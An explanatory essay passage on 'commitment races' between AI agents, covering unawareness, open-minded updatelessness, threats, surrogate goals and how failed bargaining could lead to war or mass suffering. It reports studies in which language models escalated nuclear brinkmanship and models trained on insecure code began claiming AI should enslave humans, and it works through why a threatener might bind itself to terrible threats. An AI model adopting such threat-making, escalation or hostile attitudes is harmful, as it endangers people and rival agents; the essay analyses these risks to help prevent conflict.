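An agent that is *unaware* that a rival might have committed has never considered the possibility, so it has no probability to weigh, whereas an agent that is merely uncertain can assign one. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a 2023 essay, studies what happens when an agent makes a commitment while unaware of a possibility and later thinks of it.

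Its main example is a game of Chicken in which the other driver can perfectly predict what Alice will do. He moves first, and she sees his move. With the payoffs used earlier, if he predicts that Alice will go straight whatever he does, he swerves and she gets 4. If he predicts that she will swerve when he goes straight, he goes straight and she gets 1. So Alice binds herself to go straight.

Alice has not considered that some drivers go straight whatever they predict. A sane driver who had bound himself before learning anything about Alice would do this, though the essay calls such a driver "crazy". Let *c* be the share of drivers like this. Always going straight then gets Alice 4(1 − *c*) − 10*c*, or 4 − 14*c*, on average. Being willing to swerve gets her 1 against either kind of driver, so it is the better policy when *c* is above 3/14, or about 21%. If *c* is 30%, committing to go straight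 gets her −0.2 on average.

Alice can't discover her mistake by asking whether learning more would be worthwhile. If she knew that 30% of drivers never swerve, her best expected payoff without further information would be 1. A reliable way to tell the two kinds of driver apart before she commits would raise that to 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1, or 3.1, so it would be worth 2.1. But since she believes there is only one kind, she thinks it would be worth nothing, and she would think so even if a crash meant a loss of 1,000.

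She could allow for her ignorance by setting aside some probability for things she hasn't thought of. This is sensible, but it wouldn't tell her whether to wait. She might have overlooked a reason to wait, or a reason to hurry, such as a rival who is about to commit. She could also look at how often she has missed something important in the past. That works well in fields where mistakes soon come to light, but mistakes about commitments don't.

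A modern AI probably wouldn't be quite as naive as Alice. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about Chicken, so the idea that a rival might also commit is probably not new to them. A more realistic risk, described in the essay, is that an AI might fail to think of some attitude to fairness that its opponents hold. This could have led the two AIs to go to war over the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, if neither had thought of the other's rule.

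Unawareness can also make an agent too soft. An AI that is afraid of conflict and has never come across Yudkowsky's idea of sometimes refusing greedy demands might bind itself to accept any offer above 20%. A proposer who found this out would offer it just over $2 out of $10.

### Why exceptions are not enough

A commitment could include a general exception that lets the agent reconsider whenever it learns of a possibility that would have changed its original choice. This is a more promising remedy for unawareness than a list of specific exceptions, which can cover only what its author has thought of.

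*Open-minded updatelessness* proposes an agent that takes account of possibilities it hadn't thought of at the start. In a game of Chicken, when the other driver goes straight, it occurs to Alice for the first time that he may never swerve. She asks what probability she should have given this at the start, then follows the policy that would have looked best given that probability. If the probability is 30%, she swerves. A *closed-minded* agent would ignore the new possibility and drive on.

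But the ordinary driver can predict this too, so he goes straight on purpose. This makes Alice think of the drivers who never swerve, and she swerves for him as well.

| Alice's policy | Against an ordinary driver | Against a driver who never swerves | Average if 30% never swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 4 | −10 | −0.2 |
| Open-minded | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Alice does better by being open-minded, even though most drivers now exploit her. If she had decided that the right probability was 10%, she would have kept going straight, and nobody could have exploited her. The essay shows that an agent can't always follow the policy that is best by its revised beliefs and also be safe from opponents who exploit what it learns. It favours following that policy.

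Alice also needs a way to decide what she *should* have believed. She might treat the two kinds of driver as equally likely, or think about how evolution or training tends to produce each kind. One popular rule is to keep the relative odds of the old possibilities unchanged when becoming aware of a new one. That rule is disputed, and it doesn't determine how likely the new possibility is, which is what Alice needs to know.

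A general exception can also be too narrow. Suppose an AI binds itself to do whatever a wiser version of itself would have wanted, and defines "wiser" as having thought of more possibilities while reasoning by the same method. The AI would still be bound to that method even if it later rejected it.

DiGiovanni accepts that a good general exception would save an agent whose only mistake was to overlook another reasonable bargaining solution, but he denies that this would end commitment races. Suppose the two AIs have each heard of both rules. Each still does better if the other adapts, so each has a reason to change its mind in response to new ideas but not in response to what the other has demanded. If both do this, they may end up in conflict even though neither has overlooked anything.

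An AI might also have reasons to stop being open-minded. According to the 2023 essay, a closed-minded policy may take less computing power to follow and be easier for other agents to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. So the pressure to commit early also pushes an AI to leave out the clause that would keep it open-minded and make early commitment less dangerous.

### The value of keeping options open

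One reader of Kokotajlo's post thought it neglected what an agent loses by giving up options. An agent that knows its predictions are unreliable will want to be able to change course. The reader expected an agent that can't break its commitments to be far more hesitant to make them than people, who can break an oath and accept the damage to their reputation.

For example, suppose a commitment suits the situation 80% of the time, gaining 2, and loses 20 the rest of the time. A person who can break it when it doesn't suit, and lose only 3, averages 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 and should make the commitment. An AI that can't break it averages 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 20 = −2.4 and should not make it.

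This is a good reason to expect caution from an AI that knows how often it is wrong. But if the AI believes the commitment will turn out badly only 2% of the time, it expects to gain 1.56 and goes ahead. A firm commitment may also gain more than a breakable one, because others are more likely to give way to it. This caution therefore weakens the pressure to commit early but does not remove it.

An agent also won't avoid a commitment just because it may regret it later. A commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* pointed out that a commitment can be rational even if you later regret it. Someone who agreed to the coin-toss offer described earlier will be sorry if the coin lands heads, but it was still a good bet. An agent has a reason to wait only if it expects to find fault with its own reasoning, and an agent with poor judgement is the least likely to expect that.

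In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo considers the objection that an AI surely wouldn't be stupid enough to commit too early, since even a human can see the bad outcome coming. He replies that an AI under pressure to commit might not yet be as smart as people in all the relevant ways, and that even an AI wiser than people might make mistakes people haven't anticipated.

The objection seems strong for dangers that people have already written about. A superintelligence would presumably understand them at least as well as the writers did, and even an early AI may have encountered the warnings in its training data. The objection is weaker for mistakes that nobody has spotted yet, and the short history of the subject suggests that there are some. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* had been online for four days when its author found the possibly fatal flaw.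 An agent that had irrevocably adopted the original proposal on the first day could not have acted on the discovery.

### Learning from people

Dai thinks people are terrible at handling threats, and doubts that AI systems that learn from people or defer to them will be much better. Governments often negotiate with terrorists, and heroes in popular films often give in to threats. Many people even obey empty threats, and Dai counts the threat of hell as one. Philosophers may not help much either, since most seem to share the intuitions behind causal decision theory, under which an agent defects against its own copy.

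Kokotajlo conceded that an AI that defers to people will be about as good at bargaining as they are. One that merely learns from people could in principle become better than them, depending on how it learns. But Clifton describes how an AI learning what someone wants from their behavior in a conflict could go wrong. It has to separate the person's goals from their biases and from their beliefs about the opponent, and if it fails, it may copy aggression that the person would not endorse on reflection.

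But an AI that resembles people may also pick up their scruples. In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, most people who could have bound themselves to taking nearly everything instead asked for about half. An AI with that habit would not be a narrow consequentialist, so premise 1 would not describe it well. Dai worries about agents that give in readily, but that weakness mainly makes them easy to exploit. It leads to conflict when others come to count on it and bind themselves to demands that someone eventually refuses.

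Dai saw two ways to do better. First, people who work on AI safety could perhaps influence what AI systems learn, since they seemed to him to have sounder intuitions about such problems than most people. Second, researchers could work out how good philosophical reasoning works in general, so that an AI could improve on its teachers. He was less hopeful about the second approach if decision theory has no simple solution, because then the theory of philosophical reasoning is unlikely to be simple either.

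People might also make bad commitments themselves, before any AI can influence the decision. A government could put weapons under the control of a system that retaliates automatically. A developer could train a model to reject unfair offers without considering what will happen when it meets a model that uses a different standard of fairness. By the time an AI is wise enough to see the problem, its makers might already have made the commitment.

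Clifton suggests writing a manual for the people who oversee AI systems, with advice on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage and which to discourage. The manual would only need to give early AI systems a good enough start that further thought improves how they bargain, not solve bargaining itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly plans to collect scenarios in which people or AIs accidentally rule out safe Pareto improvements and turn them into a short checklist. The center acknowledges that a checklist may not help much if most of the danger comes from the pressure of commitment races in general.

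### Evidence from current models

The most direct evidence about AI systems' judgement in this area is informal. In its April 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that the models it had used were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to bargaining that leave everyone at least as well off. The models struggled even when the researchers gave them plenty of background, though they helped with some conceptual tasks. The agenda gives no scores, and developers have since released much stronger models.

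The Center plans proper tests of whether models endorse commitments that would unwisely rule out such improvements, or fail to consider them when they matter. It thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining problems, and it isn't sure how much it can learn about future systems from the results.

Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues (2024) tested a related ability in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. The questions cover situations where another agent predicts your choice or reasons much as you do. Some have answers that all decision theorists accept, and others ask for a view on disputed matters. Models that did better on the questions with accepted answers tended to favour *evidential decision theory* more, which tells an agent to treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will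 choose.

That attitude could help similar AIs cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. It is less clear that it would help in a commitment race. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence might conclude that a similar rival is committing too, but it could learn little about a rival unlike itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk also cites later work by Cooper and colleagues for the claim that such attitudes do not correct themselves. If so, an AI could become much more capable without changing its basic view of rational choice, and might pass that view on to its successors.

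Three language models also engaged in brinkmanship when Kenneth Payne (2026), a scholar of strategy, had them act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers in *AI Arms and Influence*. Their threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and conflict sped up when both sides were highly credible. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though some reduced the level of violence.

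These models did not give way like the cowards of premise 1, but their refusal did not prevent conflict. The study gives some support to Clifton's warning that more credible commitments can make conflict worse. It is weaker evidence about early commitment, because the leaders could change course from one turn to the next. The models also had nothing to lose, and may have been imitating crises described in their training data.

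None of these studies measures commitment races directly. A direct test would let an AI make a binding commitment, and give it both a real advantage for committing first and a good reason to keep thinking. The AI would have to discover for itself that the other side might be doing the same. To address Kokotajlo's worry, the test would also have to include a danger the AI had not already read about.

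### When waiting is the mistake

An AI that always waited could also do harm, because some good agreements are possible only while neither side knows how things will turn out. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares them to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning, but only if they agree to it before lightning strikes.

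In its main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of winning a contest for advanced AI. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each country values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. An even chance of 10,000 or 1 is then worth only as much as a certain 100, so both would much prefer an agreement that gives them 5,000 each.

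As it becomes clearer who will win, the agreement becomes harder to reach.

| Chance that the stronger side wins | Least the stronger side would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Would both accept 5,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | No |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 | No |

An even split becomes impossible once one side's chance of winning passes about 92%. If both sides waited until they fully understood their situation, the loser would have nothing left to offer, like the losing AI in Dai's example of paperclips and staples.

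This does not contradict the commitment race argument, because neither side gains anything here by committing first. The agreement binds nobody until both have accepted it, which makes it a multilateral commitment in Dafoe and colleagues' sense. No court can compel two great powers to honor it, so Forethought suggests that each might hand some authority to AI systems designed to punish any breach, even when punishment no longer helps. A state with such a system could presumably also use it to back a demand.

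The parties could still agree to something foolish. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. People who lose an insurance bet may regret it only because of how things turned out, whereas many voucher holders could fairly say that they had not understood what they were selling.

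Forethought discusses several safeguards. Society could bar anyone from staking more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. The parties could agree that a future AI model may cancel the deal if it finds that they misjudged the terms, given what they could have known. That clause would be harder to exploit than a promise to withdraw whenever demands clash, because making a larger demand would not trigger it. An agreement could also expire, but then each side might race to gain the stronger position before they renegotiate.

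Some protection against conflict may depend on committing early. A *surrogate goal* is a harmless goal, such as preventing someone from simulating clouds, that an AI adopts as a target for threats. If the AI responds to threats against this goal just as it would to threats against what it really values, an opponent can threaten the surrogate goal instead, and nobody suffers much if the opponent carries out the threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this may work only if the AI adopts the goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, the AI could start by demanding more, because it would expect threats to target something it doesn't care about. The Center therefore worries that training AI systems to be cautious about commitments in general might delay this one until it is too late.

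## From failed bargaining to war and mass suffering

A failed bargain need not be a catastrophe. Two AIs that each insist on 60% of a resource might leave it unused, which is wasteful but hurts nobody. A commitment race leads to something much worse only if several agents are powerful enough that none can overrule the rest, and if they can destroy or hurt what the others value. Some of them must also carry out threats, with nobody else able to intervene.

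A *suffering risk* is a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk works to reduce such risks, mainly by looking for ways to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center, Clifton (2020) warned that the losses from failed bargaining could grow enormously as the bargainers become more powerful. The agenda treats commitment races as one danger among several. It also covers people who use narrow but powerful AI tools, so the danger doesn't depend on AI systems having their own goals.

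### Rivals of comparable power

One reader of Kokotajlo's post agreed with most of it but doubted that it was very important, arguing that raw power matters more than the upper hand in a negotiation. If the worst an agent can do to you is inflict a loss of 5, its threats can't make you give up more than 5. A weak agent can't do you much harm, while a very strong one can but probably doesn't need your cooperation. The reader concluded that threats matter only between agents of similar strength, or when destroying things is much easier than creating them, and thought both unlikely.

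Kokotajlo replies that agents able to commit would still be under pressure to do so early. This is a reason to expect a race, but not to think that much would depend on it.

Nuclear weapons are a better answer, because they already make destruction cheap. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (February 2026), an essay on how fanatical movements could affect the far future, gives the example of North Korea. The country's economy produces only about $30 billion a year, but it can deter far richer countries from intervening by threatening enormous damage.

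The essay also suggests that future technology may favour defence. Conquest would then be harder, but weak and hostile powers would survive more easily. A strong defence also protects only the territory behind it. If digital minds can suffer, an opponent could threaten an AI that cares about suffering wherever it occurs by creating such minds on its own territory and hurting them.

A single dominant AI would have no rivals to race. Clifton accepts that this would make conflict less likely, at least once the AI had become dominant, but doubts that the full analysis is so simple. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which distributions of power are safest, and rivals might fight to become dominant.

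Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus think several powers are more likely than one. According to the essay on fanaticism, in January 2026 they put the chance of a "multipolar" outcome at 74% for *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. That was up from 67% the previous August and about 50% in 2024. The forecast covers only the first step towards disaster and doesn't measure how evenly matched the powers would be.

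Kokotajlo grants that bargaining might not matter much on Earth if one AI became far more powerful than the others, but says acausal bargaining would still be a worry because that AI could have rivals in places it can never reach. Some readers doubt that acausal bargaining will ever happen. If they are right, a dominant AI would have nobody to race unless it later met others in space.

### Why a carried-out threat can be worse than war

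Much of the suffering in an ordinary war is a side effect. An army that wants an oil field would often be content if the defenders left. A threatener, however, chooses a harm *because* it is bad for the target. It therefore has a reason to find out what the target would hate most, which may be the torture of people if the target cares about them.

Yudkowsky describes this as inverting someone's *utility function*. A utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them, and inverting it means aiming for the outcomes the agent wants least. Yudkowsky would not do this to an opponent even in retaliation. He imagines a fictional society that teaches its children to destroy anyone who inverts utility functions, but never to invert that person's utility function in return.

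A simple game in Clifton's 2020 agenda shows how a threat can end in harm that neither side wants. The target's payoff is listed first.

| | Threatener makes the threat | Threatener makes no threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Target would give in** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Target would refuse** | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the target refuses, the threatener gives up 2 to hurt the target by 10 and gets nothing in return. But the threatener has to bind itself before it knows how the target will respond. If it thinks the target will give in with probability *p*, the threat is worth 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 7*p* − 2. This is positive when *p* is above 2/7, or about 29%. A threatener may therefore have good reason to make a threat that it will probably have to carry out.

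A threatener may also have a reason to choose a more terrible threat. Suppose the target would lose 5 by giving in, and doubts that the threatener is committed. If the threatened harm is 10, the target does better by giving in only if it thinks the threatener is more than 50% likely to follow through. If the harm is 1,000, any chance above 0.5% is enough. An agent that can't easily prove its commitment can therefore make up for this by threatening something worse. But other agents may unite against anyone who makes extreme threats.

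### Good values and bad commitments

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo imagines that we create an AI with good values and it gets into fights "across the multiverse" with agents that have other values. He writes, "We'd wish we built a paperclip maximizer instead." A paperclip maximizer, the standard example of an AI indifferent to people, would use everything, including us, to make paperclips.

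Kokotajlo doesn't explain why that could be better, but Clifton suggests a reason in a research agenda: failures of cooperation may be especially harmful when they involve threats against powerful agents that represent human values. Someone who wants to threaten an AI that cares about people has a reason to hurt people, whereas someone who wants to threaten a paperclip maximizer will threaten to destroy paperclips, which causes no suffering.

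Suppose a good future is worth 100 to humanity, extinction 0, and a future in which someone carries out a threat against people −1,000. If an AI with good values runs a risk *r* of the last outcome and otherwise brings about the good future, the expected value is 100(1 − *r*) − 1,000*r* = 100 − 1,100*r*. This is worse than extinction if *r* is above about 9%. If the carried-out threat is worth −100,000 instead, the threshold falls to about 0.1%.

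Kokotajlo doesn't estimate this risk, and the comparison makes the paperclip maximizer look safer than it is. It might threaten other agents that care about people, as it does in the story about the civilization of 2050. Its opponents would have one less reason to hurt people, but the AI itself would be willing to hurt them.

### Why an agent would go through with it

Once the target has refused, the threatener in Clifton's game would do better to drop the threat. It carries out the threat only if it has bound itself to do so or wants the harm for its own sake.

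Clifton treats incompatible commitments as a central example of how rational agents could end up in catastrophic conflict. An AI could prove how strong it is or what it has promised by letting a rival inspect a copy of it, but this would prevent a clash only if the inspection came before both had committed. DiGiovanni expects that an agent will rarely commit to hurting anyone who refuses its demands, because it would probably need extreme values and little to lose to take such a risk.

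People may also make AI commitments rigid on purpose because, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues, a human override makes them less credible. Rigid commitments could also trigger one another. If several countries had automatic systems like Perimeter, a false alarm in one could cause a launch that activated the others.

The number of possible clashes also grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and if each pair had an independent 1% chance of a clash, the chance of at least one clash would be about 36%. If the agents had also bound themselves to punish anyone who attacked an ally, a single clash could draw in all ten.

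Clifton suggests further rounds of bargaining as a safeguard. Two agents could commit in advance to try a second procedure if their demands clash, and a third if they clash over the second. If each procedure failed independently one time in ten, all three would fail only one time in a thousand. But agents that disagree about a fair division may disagree about a fair procedure for the same reasons, so the real risk would probably be higher.

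A surrogate goal can make the threat harmless, though it does not prevent the clash. In Clifton's game, the target would make its surrogate goal slightly easier to attack than what it truly values, which gives a threatener that only wants its demand met a reason to threaten the surrogate goal instead.

On its *Research* page, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes the 2020 agenda as still influential, especially on its work on safe Pareto improvements, which include surrogate goals. This work is one of the Center's two main research areas, and the Center has published plans to continue it in 2027. The Center expects AIs to use such improvements by default but gives no probability.

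### Agents that want the harm

Surrogate goals offer little protection against an agent that wants its opponents to suffer, because such an agent has no reason to switch to a harmless target. Clifton describes two extreme kinds of agent that might prefer conflict to any deal. A purely *spiteful* agent wants whatever its opponent wants least. An *unforgiving* agent would rather punish its opponent forever than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Two unforgiving agents that prefer different settlements behave as though they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit.

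Clifton thinks such extremes are unlikely, but milder versions also make war more likely. In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100, war costs each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning everything. Without spite, war is worth $30 to each state on average, so each prefers any larger share to war. If each state counts every dollar the other gets as a loss of 50 cents to itself, the average value of war falls to $30 − $15 = $15. A share of *x* dollars is then worth *x* − 0.5(100 − *x*), which is more than 15 only if *x* is above about 43. If each state counts the other's dollar as a loss of a full dollar, $50 each is the only split that neither finds worse than war.

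| Loss from each dollar the other side gets | Shares that both sides prefer to war |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $30 to $70 |
| 50 cents | $43 to $57 |
| $1 | None, though an even split is as good as war |

Spite therefore leaves less room for mistakes. Two states that each bound themselves to demand $55 would always clash, but without spite they would have had many other deals to choose from before binding themselves.

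An AI could acquire such attitudes by accident. The Center's other main research area is the characters, or "personas", that AI models take on in training. In one study on its research page, Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code. The models also began to give malicious advice and claim that AI should enslave humans. Some gave harmful responses of this broader kind in up to half of cases. These models weren't bargaining with anyone, but the result shows that training can produce hostile behaviour that nobody asked for.

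An AI could also get such values from the people who control it. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, the worst futures may come from AI that faithfully serves fanatics. Fanatics often treat something as sacred, so they see any compromise over it as a betrayal. The essay also suggests that fanatics' threats are more credible than their promises. A group that considers you evil may well attack you, but you have little reason to trust it to help you later.

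A footnote in the essay describes the connection between fanaticism and commitment races as unclear. Fanaticism could make these races more or less dangerous. An agent whose values already make its threats credible has less need to bind itself early, and others may give way to it. But two such agents with incompatible demands could end up in the same deadlock as two agents that had raced to commit.

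The essay also reports a survey about punishment. After excluding careless or inconsistent responses, it analysed the answers of 1,084 adults in six countries. Some respondents agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever, answered "forever" when asked separately how long the punishment should last, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. They made up 11–14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

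These figures don't show how many people would create a hell. The samples were not representative, almost two thirds of the original 3,082 respondents were excluded, and people may answer abstract questions without much thought. But even a few people with such views could cause mass suffering if they controlled powerful AI, without any bargain failing. A single dominant AI would not prevent this if it served them.

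### Who could stop it

Threats and costly fights are rare in settled societies, but Kokotajlo doubts that we can count on the same among AI systems. Clifton's 2020 agenda describes one way laws help. Courts enforce ordinary contracts, but people typically can't arrange for the state to lock them up if they fail to carry out a threat. People can therefore use the law to make useful commitments but have no convenient way to use it for dangerous ones. An AI that could bind itself by changing its own code would not need a court to make either kind of commitment.

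Rivals could watch each other instead. Clifton notes that a country that closely monitors a rival will probably notice if the rival starts building a doomsday device. But monitoring also gives the rival a reason to build one, since a threat works only if its target knows about it. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

Outsiders may be unable or unwilling to intervene. The essay on fanaticism points out that voters may care little about distant victims, and that the usually valuable norm against interfering in other countries can protect brutal governments. In the Second World War, the United States joined the Allies only in late 1941, after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Intervention might be even harder in a future war between well-defended civilizations far apart in space.

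Kokotajlo thinks a society of AI systems could still turn out reasonably well. The most capable ones might exploit the rest, but he compares this to human elites ruling over everyone else, which he considers typically "not that bad". Dai replied that this comparison relies on limits that superintelligence could remove. Once its victims had built it a loyal AI, an exploiter would no longer need their labour or fear a rebellion.

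The master on Parfit's island had to leave the slave's life worth living, but a master who could threaten something worse than death would not have to.

But an exploiter that has taken everything may have no further reason to hurt anyone. Dai's scenario leads to mass suffering mainly if the victims refuse its demands and the exploiter has bound itself to punish them, or if the exploiter wants them to suffer anyway.
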